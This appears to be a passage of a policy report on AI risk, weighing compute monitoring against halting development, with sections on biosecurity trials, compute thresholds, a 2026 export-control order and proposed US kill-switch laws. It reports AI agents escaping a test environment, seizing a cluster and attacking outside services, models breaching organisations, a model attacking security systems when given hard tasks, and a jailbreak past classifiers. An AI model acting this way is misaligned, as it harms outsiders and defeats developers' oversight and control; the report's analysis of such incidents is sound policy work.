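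Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out why AI had helped so little. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method at the computer before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials with the right method, which raises the completion rate to 41%. People who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory, so correct advice might not have helped the others as much. Still, bad advice was probably part of the problem, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

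Other studies have found larger effects on computer-based work than on laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews one in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials, reports that this study had 57 participants and lists two trials from 2024 that found no significant benefit.

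The biologists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that lack of laboratory experience offers little protection against biological misuse, because the simplest route requires only basic skills. This is an expert judgement based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial measuring what beginners can do.

A laboratory trial of 2026 models would help settle the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed.

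Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a human-caused outbreak as costly as COVID-19 is 0.1%. Doubling that chance would add $16 billion a year to the expected loss. Monitoring that costs $1 billion a year would then be worthwhile if it removed at least 6% of the added risk. A halt that costs $150 billion a year would not be worthwhile on this ground even if it removed all the added risk.

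### Agents that act without permission

An AI system can attack outsiders without a hostile user, as unreleased OpenAI models did in July 2026. The models broke out of their isolated environment during a test of hacking ability. The Institute for Progress reports that they took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

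Similar but less elaborate cases soon became public. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). AISI also found unsanctioned behaviour by agents in an exercise that tested seven models on simulated networks over 122 runs.

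These reports describe break-ins at a handful of organisations, with harm far below the $100 billion loss considered earlier. The incidents still matter because they happened while companies were testing models internally, so rules about which customers may use a model would not have prevented them. The models also seem to have been cheating on a task, which is a fairly ordinary cause. OpenAI has since tested whether its models, when given very hard tasks, attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra did in none.

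This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and designed them around an incident it already knew about, so they may not reveal new forms of the problem. OpenAI also says the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, a rule requiring the same safeguards for internal tests would have been enough to prevent it.

The company nevertheless stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring. It delayed one of its largest training runs until 28 August, when new safety requirements were in place. The halt was voluntary and narrow, had a stated condition for ending, and did not depend on an estimate of extinction risk.

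### What each danger justifies

A halt to training cannot remove a model that people already use. Governments can address misuse of such a model more directly by limiting access to its most dangerous abilities and protecting its weights from theft. The Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies agree on security guidelines for weights and test them in a government facility. It also wants the government to track sales of American chips, which would help officials find organisations that could run many copies of a stolen model.

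The table gives the main remedy for each source of harm.

| Source of harm | Most direct remedy | What compute monitoring adds | Support for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers misuse a company's model | Limits on access | Little, since the company already sees their requests | None; the company can withdraw the service |
| Thieves copy the weights | Better security at the company | A chance of finding large clusters that run stolen copies | Weak, unless companies cannot protect new models |
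| People misuse an open-weight model | Tests before release and stronger defences afterwards | A record of who could run many copies | None for models already released |
| Agents escape during training or internal tests | Isolation and monitoring | A list of sites to inspect | Strong, until the company can contain them |
| Automated AI research outpaces human oversight | Limits on that research | Signs that companies are moving chips to it | Strong, for that research only |

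Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make access limits much less effective. After release, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Refusing to release a new model also does little good if people can already download one that is just as dangerous. Reflection took this into account before releasing its Beam model. In a small trial described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), beginners used either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and its results were not statistically significant, but this is the right comparison for judging how much danger a release would add.

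Supporters of a halt can reply that someone will eventually steal, copy or release every dangerous model, so the only safe time to stop is before training. This is a serious argument for future models, but it depends on access limits and weight security failing, and the halt would require every capable developer to stop, including those in rival countries.

Harm during internal use gives a more direct reason to halt development, because the company cannot prevent it just by withholding the system from the public. That reason lasts only until the company can contain its models. At the $150 billion annual cost used earlier, a two-week pause across the whole industry would have cost about $6 billion. It would have been worth that if it cut the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by about 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,800. That is plausible if companies use the two weeks to fix a known weakness.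 To justify a halt of several years, they would have to keep finding improvements that they could not make while development continued.

Governments may need the power to order a pause because a company about to lose its lead might not stop after an incident like the one that led OpenAI to pause. OpenAI's own pause does not show this need, since it was voluntary. The risk that a competitor would continue supports building the ability to halt specified internal work until inspectors confirm that the weakness is gone. A government can impose such an order on its own companies without a treaty, so justifying verification of an international limit would require a further argument.

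### Training compute is a poor measure of danger

Some proposals, including MIRI's draft treaty, identify dangerous systems by the number of FLOP used to train them. MIRI's draft assumes that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a developer seven months behind the leader could match its model with about half the computation, and a limit set at the size of the leader's training run would not cover the second model.

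Other developers catch up in about that time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models by their success at hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

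These measurements may not predict the next few months, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before the large jump in April. If the lag stayed between four and seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model for hacking so far, according to The Decoder, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

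Training also determines only part of what a model can do. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI found that each tenfold increase in the compute a model uses during an attack improves its performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of a ceiling. Two people with the same model can therefore pose quite different threats, depending on how much compute they can afford.

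At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight but got less far. A register of large clusters will not detect someone who spends $46 on rented chips. It would not have revealed the escape of OpenAI's agents either, because they were working in a data centre that any register would already have listed.

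Biology is an even harder case for compute controls. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used relatively small models trained on genetic data to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses do not infect people, but the work shows that useful biological design does not require the largest general-purpose models. A compute threshold low enough to catch specialised models might also cover much ordinary research.

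Training compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine first. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes that governments test every model above a threshold and restrict only those that prove dangerous. Testing all models would burden small companies and waste effort on models very unlikely to be dangerous. AISI's results fit this proposal fairly well, because new hacking abilities have consistently appeared first in the most advanced closed models. The article covers only how to detect a new danger, not how to handle its later spread to smaller models.

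A threshold is therefore much better suited to monitoring than to a halt. Officials can lower a monitoring threshold or add other criteria if it misses a model that looked harmless. But a ban that misses a dangerous model imposes all the burdens of a halt without preventing the harm it was meant to prevent.

### Should governments restrict AI or strengthen defences?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against trying to protect society by keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because this is hard to enforce and makes society brittle. If many products depend on the same few models, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it. If a developer's weights leak or a rival learns to train its own model, people who relied on restricting access have no other protection. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience,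 the ability to prevent or absorb harm wherever someone misuses AI.

Because open-weight models lag only briefly behind the frontier, restrictions may keep a dangerous ability scarce for only four to seven months, and society will need other defences soon afterwards. AI can help build them. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of its own research platform for weaknesses. It found and fixed several, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. According to a UK government account of similar work, many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well when the process is well designed. Defenders may therefore not need the best model, though the same is presumably true of attackers.

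Restricting access can help make society more resilient. OpenAI gives its most advanced hacking tools first to a small group of testers, and plans to offer them next to people who defend computer systems. AISI sees the lag between the leading closed models and open-weight ones as time for defenders to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against a plan to keep AI scarce indefinitely than against one that gives defenders a few months' head start. It hardly applies to a register of chips, which restricts nobody. They also favour more monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails.

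The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some fields favour attackers. The Institute for Progress calls an area "offense-dominant" if people cannot develop or deploy defences in time to counter a new danger. Much of cybersecurity may not be offense-dominant, because a defender who finds a flaw can fix it and send the fix to every user. However, hospitals and power companies often run old systems that they cannot update quickly. Biological defences can take much longer to develop and deploy. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public almost a year after scientists identified the virus, despite enormous spending.

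This reply is a good reason for some kind of restriction, but not necessarily for governments to restrict compute. Defences are probably slowest in biology, where small models can also be useful. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can check their orders whatever model the customer used. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends several layers of protection, including limits on access, screening of the materials needed for a weapon, and detection of misuse. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times.

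Compute controls have a clearer role when an attack needs many copies of a model at once, or when the most capable systems pose a danger that smaller ones cannot yet pose. Governments could then use the controls to delay these threats while other defences improve. The length of delay needed depends on how quickly those defences improve, which nobody has measured well.

### What would change the case

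AISI plans to test models against networks with active defenders. If models that can take over undefended networks kept failing these tests, the case for relying on resilience would be stronger. It would be stronger still if open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview without successful attacks becoming more common or more damaging. If the models beat active defenders, or attackers exploited flaws faster than organisations could fix them, governments would have more reason to restrict access.

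Repeating the 153-person biology trial with newer models would be very informative. If 6.6% of the control group again completed the core tasks, the fivefold effect that worried forecasters would mean about 33% of the AI group did. A difference that large would probably be detectable even with the same number of participants. It would justify stricter access limits and better screening of materials, but it would justify a halt only if those measures failed and more capable models increased the danger further.

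More escapes by agents would be the best evidence for halting development, especially if they happened under the safeguards introduced since July. They would suggest that companies cannot contain their models while continuing to improve them. Several years of testing more capable agents without an escape would count against a halt, provided outsiders could check the companies' records.

The case for monitoring depends partly on where the computing for an attack takes place. If investigators traced serious attacks to large clusters unknown to the authorities, a register of chips would be clearly worth having. If most attacks ran on a few rented chips, governments would learn more from cloud providers' customer records.

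## Legal powers that need no finding of extinction risk

In June 2026 the US government made a company withdraw two frontier models because of what hackers might do with them. It used export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology from hostile countries, and no official had to estimate the chance of human extinction. Other laws refer to harms far smaller than extinction, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Most of these laws give governments more power to monitor AI than to stop it.

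### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few approved organisations could use it, for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. The government learned of this, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United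 States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, who said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

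Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account, saying that the letter lacked specific details of the security concern and that the jailbreak was little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

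If those tests are accurate, the order removed almost none of the risk from this jailbreak, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests and had a strong interest in the result. Its two posts do not mention the earlier request that Sacks describes. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot determine how much risk the order removed.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

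Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI, the government's AI centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access resumed the next day. Lutnick said it did so because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for research.

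### Can export law control a model?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department normally publishes its rules, but it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

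Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations authorises a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground requires officials to show that a disaster is likely or how large it would be.

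It is unclear whether either ground covers what the letter did. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. Model weights would have been easier to restrict. The Biden administration put some of them under export control in January 2025, although the next administration chose not to enforce the rule. But people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but let its customers keep using the model.

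The Commerce Department also had to treat using a model as an export. But it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no underlying technology or code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had this power. Finally, the letter covered every foreign person, although section 744.22(b) concerns particular countries.

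Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, so the models were unavailable while the order's legality was in doubt.

### What the order could not stop

The case for building a halt capability in advance partly depends on governments being unable to improvise one. The June order weakens that argument for models that a domestic company runs on its own or rented servers, because it needed only one official's signature and took two such models off the market within hours.

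But the order would have been a poor way to stop training, because Anthropic's American employees could have kept developing the next model. Excluding foreign employees might have slowed the work, but Rozenshtein points out that it could also have kept out researchers needed to fix the problem.

The halt to deployment affected Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. The licence requirement did not apply to them, so a company that checked its customers' passports could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. The next order of this kind may therefore stop much less.

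The government can also influence AI developers without a legal order. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, and that it had told officials who those partners were. The developer had good reason to agree, because a competitor had just lost its best products overnight.

### Harms and thresholds in other laws

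The Commerce Department proposed a form of compute monitoring in September 2024. American companies would have had to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 FLOP and any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly 50,000 H100 chips at the low-precision speed used earlier. They would also have had to describe their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. The legal authority was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the government to collect information about industries important to defence. The executive order behind the proposal addressed models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control.

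President Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025, and the department never adopted the reporting rule. A future president could propose the rule again, but a later one could end it in the same way. Monitoring is most useful over many years, so it needs a firmer legal basis than an executive order.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep them from the Chinese military. Officials can refuse a licence, but they cannot easily locate a chip once it has left the country. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Lawmakers want to attach provisions from this bill and several others to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One of the others would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving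 it remote access to them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to deal with Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

The European Union's AI Act covers a broader range of harms. It defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is one of these models. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

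The European Commission can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it if it refuses. This is the clearest power to halt deployment in any of these laws, and it requires no finding of extinction risk. But it covers only models that companies make available in the EU, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep training its successor elsewhere.

California and New York set numerical thresholds for the harms their AI laws cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without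 meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Loss of control therefore counts as a possible cause of a disaster of this size, and no one has to claim that it would be permanent.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The state later amended the law to follow California's much more closely and dropped the ban. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

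| Instrument | Harm named | Trigger | Power to monitor | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 12 June 2026 | Use by foreign military-intelligence services | Commerce Department's judgement that the risk is unacceptable | None | Foreign nationals' use of two models |
| 2024 reporting proposal (abandoned) | Threats to national security, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Training run above 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second | Quarterly reports | None |
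| US chip export controls | Mainly foreign military use | Chip performance and destination | Licence records | Refusal of exports |
| Chip Security Act (pending) | Diversion of chips to prohibited users | Export of a controlled chip | Location checks | None |
| Remote Access Security Act (pending) | Threats to national security from remote use | Foreign use of controlled technology over a network | Licence records | Refusal of remote access |
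| EU AI Act | Serious effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notification, evaluations and incident reports | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans and incident reports, normally within 15 days | None |
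| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | Safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | None |

A $1 billion threshold sets only the smallest event that counts, and the same reports would help officials notice much larger dangers. Preventing one $1 billion loss every few years would not pay for a monitoring programme that cost $1 billion a year, but the reporting duties in state laws cost far less than a national inspection system.

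MIRI's draft treaty caps training compute at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. A developer that exceeds the European or Californian threshold has to do more paperwork and testing, but can continue training.

### The White House accord

Three months after withdrawing the controls on Anthropic, the administration tried a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

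The accord has some advantages over the June order. Six companies accepted the same commitments, and everybody knew what they had agreed to. But the accord is only "morally binding", in Trump's words, so a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty. The commitments do not let an official inspect a data centre or stop a model, and if an auditor discovers a danger, the company can ignore it.

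### What Congress has proposed since the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a united Democratic Party would need at most 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

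The best known of the bills is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to limit access to a system, reduce its computing power, disable particular functions or shut it down. If a serious incident occurred, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, and its inspectors could check that they had complied.

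Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the Act's triggers, which include unintended AI behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage, and a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down or hides its actions from monitoring. The response would have to be proportionate. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

Even so, the bill would probably not have covered either of the summer's best-known incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to outside users. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and had escaped during a test. The Fable 5 jailbreak involved a person misusing a model rather than a model acting against its developer's intentions. Fable 5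 may also have been too new, because the bill covers systems that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Regulators could perhaps avoid this problem by counting earlier versions as the same system, but Congress could avoid it more reliably by changing the revenue test.

The bill also covers a system only if training it costs more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its 16-bit peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the bill's threshold is close to California's for now. But as computing becomes cheaper, $100 million will buy more FLOP, and a model as capable as today's could fall outside the law.

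The $100 million damage trigger is much too small to justify a general halt by itself. If an industry-wide halt cost $150 billion a year, as in the cheaper case used earlier, it would cost more than $100 million in about six hours. The bill's orders more sensibly apply to the system involved. Officials would need evidence of worse damage to come before keeping even that system off for long.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the commerce secretary a broader power to suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". This would cover training, and also internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, if the secretary judged the danger serious enough. The bill uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and would create a system of independent auditors.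 Trahan has since been revising it to let states keep stricter rules and to require disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

Three members of Congress from both parties published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that includes safety plans, incident reports and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Because the danger must be immediate, this too would be an emergency power and a poor basis for a halt lasting decades.

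Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much closer to MIRI's policy. The bill dates from September, but Casar has continued to promote it since the elections. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If any one of these abilities were enough to meet the definition, some existing models might already qualify.

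An earlier summary of the bill also covered systems able to dominate humans, such as by overthrowing the US government. Such domination is close to permanent disempowerment, which an argument without extinction risk also has to leave out. The pause would be easier to defend separately, as a way to give a new agency time to start work, if the pause had a deadline. Without one, a slow Congress could prolong the pause for years by failing to create the agency.

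Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a narrower restriction on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he suggested a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Amodei still opposes a general pause. The waiting period would halt one use of each new model for a fixed time, so its disruption would be much easier to limit than that of a ban. It would help only if somebody could find and fix problems in that time.

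Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks Congress may have enough votes to override a veto on incident reporting and kill switches, but not on rules strong enough to slow the AI race. He is less certain about the votes for kill switches than about those for stricter chip controls, which members of both parties already support. He also suggests adding measures to the defence bill and other legislation that a president can't easily veto.

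### The risk of arbitrary use

An official with a grudge can also misuse a power broad enough to cover unfamiliar dangers. The June order is an awkward example because the government had been in conflict with Anthropic for months. In February the Department of War had declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic was still fighting in court. After the order, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, celebrated having removed Anthropic from the Pentagon. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, and it kept the letter secret.

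None of this proves that officials meant to punish the company. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is a good reason to worry about it before other models. The administration also restored access within three weeks, although a long legal dispute would have harmed Anthropic much more. Still, suspicion is reasonable when a government publishes neither its evidence nor its standard, and companies that expect such secrecy may be less willing to report problems.

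Broad discretion also allows officials to do too little. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce Department investigators spent months looking into suspected chip smuggling by Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. After lawyers for Nvidia contacted them, Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce placed Megaspeed under trade restrictions only in November 2026, after the case became a public scandal. Therefore, people who want strict compute monitoring have as much reason to dislike unchecked discretion as people who fear a needless halt.

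The administration has not always favoured clear rules as an alternative. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in February it told Utah's senate it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It may have objected partly to regulation by individual states. But four months later it used a far more drastic power with no published standard.

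### Would a statute help?

Most critics of the June order do not object to the government having the power to stop a dangerous model. In its statement, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also thinks Congress needs to set standards and procedures. A good statute would specify what officials must show, involve experts from outside the department giving the order, and let the company appeal.

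Technical standards are the least developed part. After the order, Anthropic and several partners drafted a way to score a jailbreak on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first point because weaker models could do the same work. A standard like this would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about in June.

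However, the companies that would have to obey this standard are also writing it, so they have reason to set it where their own models pass. The government could publish its own standard without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests using an existing export-control category for new technologies to list the technical features that concern officials. The rule would then apply to every developer with a similar model, which would make it much harder to single one out.

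Outside assessment is hard to arrange. CAISI has the expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce official would license the independent auditors, and the commerce secretary could order a halt. An auditor who depends on the department for a licence may hesitate to contradict it. Congress could have a different agency license the auditors, or at least require them to publish their conclusions with dangerous details removed.

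Careful assessment also conflicts with speed. Testers spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses in Fable 5 before its release, and nobody can repeat that in an afternoon during an attack. A better arrangement would let the government issue an order immediately, but the order would expire after, say, 21 days unless outside assessors confirmed the danger. In June, 18 days were enough to test the safeguards, train a new classifier and reach an agreement. A halt to training might need longer, because learning why a model misbehaves can be much harder than blocking one kind of request.

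An appeal would fill a gap, since the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. Even a successful appeal might come after a three-week order had ended, but it would still discourage similar orders, especially if the law required the government to give the judge its evidence.

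No wording can remove all discretion. Somebody must decide whether a catastrophe is imminent, and one of the Kill Switch Act's triggers, "a goal its developer never intended", could describe ordinary software faults. Requiring a proportionate response limits the damage from a mistake, and an expiry date limits it further. A register of large clusters needs fewer of these protections, because an official who misuses it can leak information or harass a company but cannot shut one down.

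A new statute would also leave the old power in place unless Congress said otherwise. A commerce secretary who found the new procedure too slow could still send another "is informed" letter. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict the use of an AI model inside the United States, and write the same standards into the Remote Access Security Act for users abroad.

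## Rivalry between states and the verification a limit would need

American law cannot stop AI development in China, so if AI gives countries military and economic power, an American halt might only let China take the lead. A Chinese halt would do the same for the United States. This is probably the most familiar objection to slowing AI down. Some writers argue instead that the rivalry is a reason for a shared limit, because they think it would make both countries safer. Part of their case holds even if AI could never cause extinction, but it depends on each country being able to check what the other is doing.

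### Why a race may defeat itself

In 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI with broadly human-level abilities before anyone else. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against such a race in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

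People who favour racing to build superintelligence assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and point out that Chinese leaders can reason the same way. If they believed the United States was about to build it, they would have to either accept permanent subordination or attack the project. They might launch a cyberattack, or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories that they hoped would not provoke nuclear retaliation. Secrecy would probably not protect the project, because its power use and the movements of well-known researchers would reveal it.

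War between nuclear powers would be a disaster even if no AI system ever escaped human control, so this argument does not depend on AI causing extinction. Katzke and Futerman also warn that racing developers could lose control of a superintelligence, which has to be set aside here along with extinction. Their remaining worry is that winning the race could destroy American democracy, because the few people in charge of a system stronger than the world's armies could ignore Congress, the courts and the police.

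They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and race only because they expect the other to. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If this conclusion is right, the two governments mainly need reassurance, and imperfect checks may be enough to provide it.

The argument is hard to dismiss because its opponents already accept its main premise. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive has less reason to fear a Chinese attack, but also much less reason to race. The weakest step is the inference that a country wanting to stop a rival's project would attack a nuclear power to do so. The argument supports only a limit on both countries, because a country that halted alone would remove its rival's reason to attack but leave the rival free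 to win the race.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

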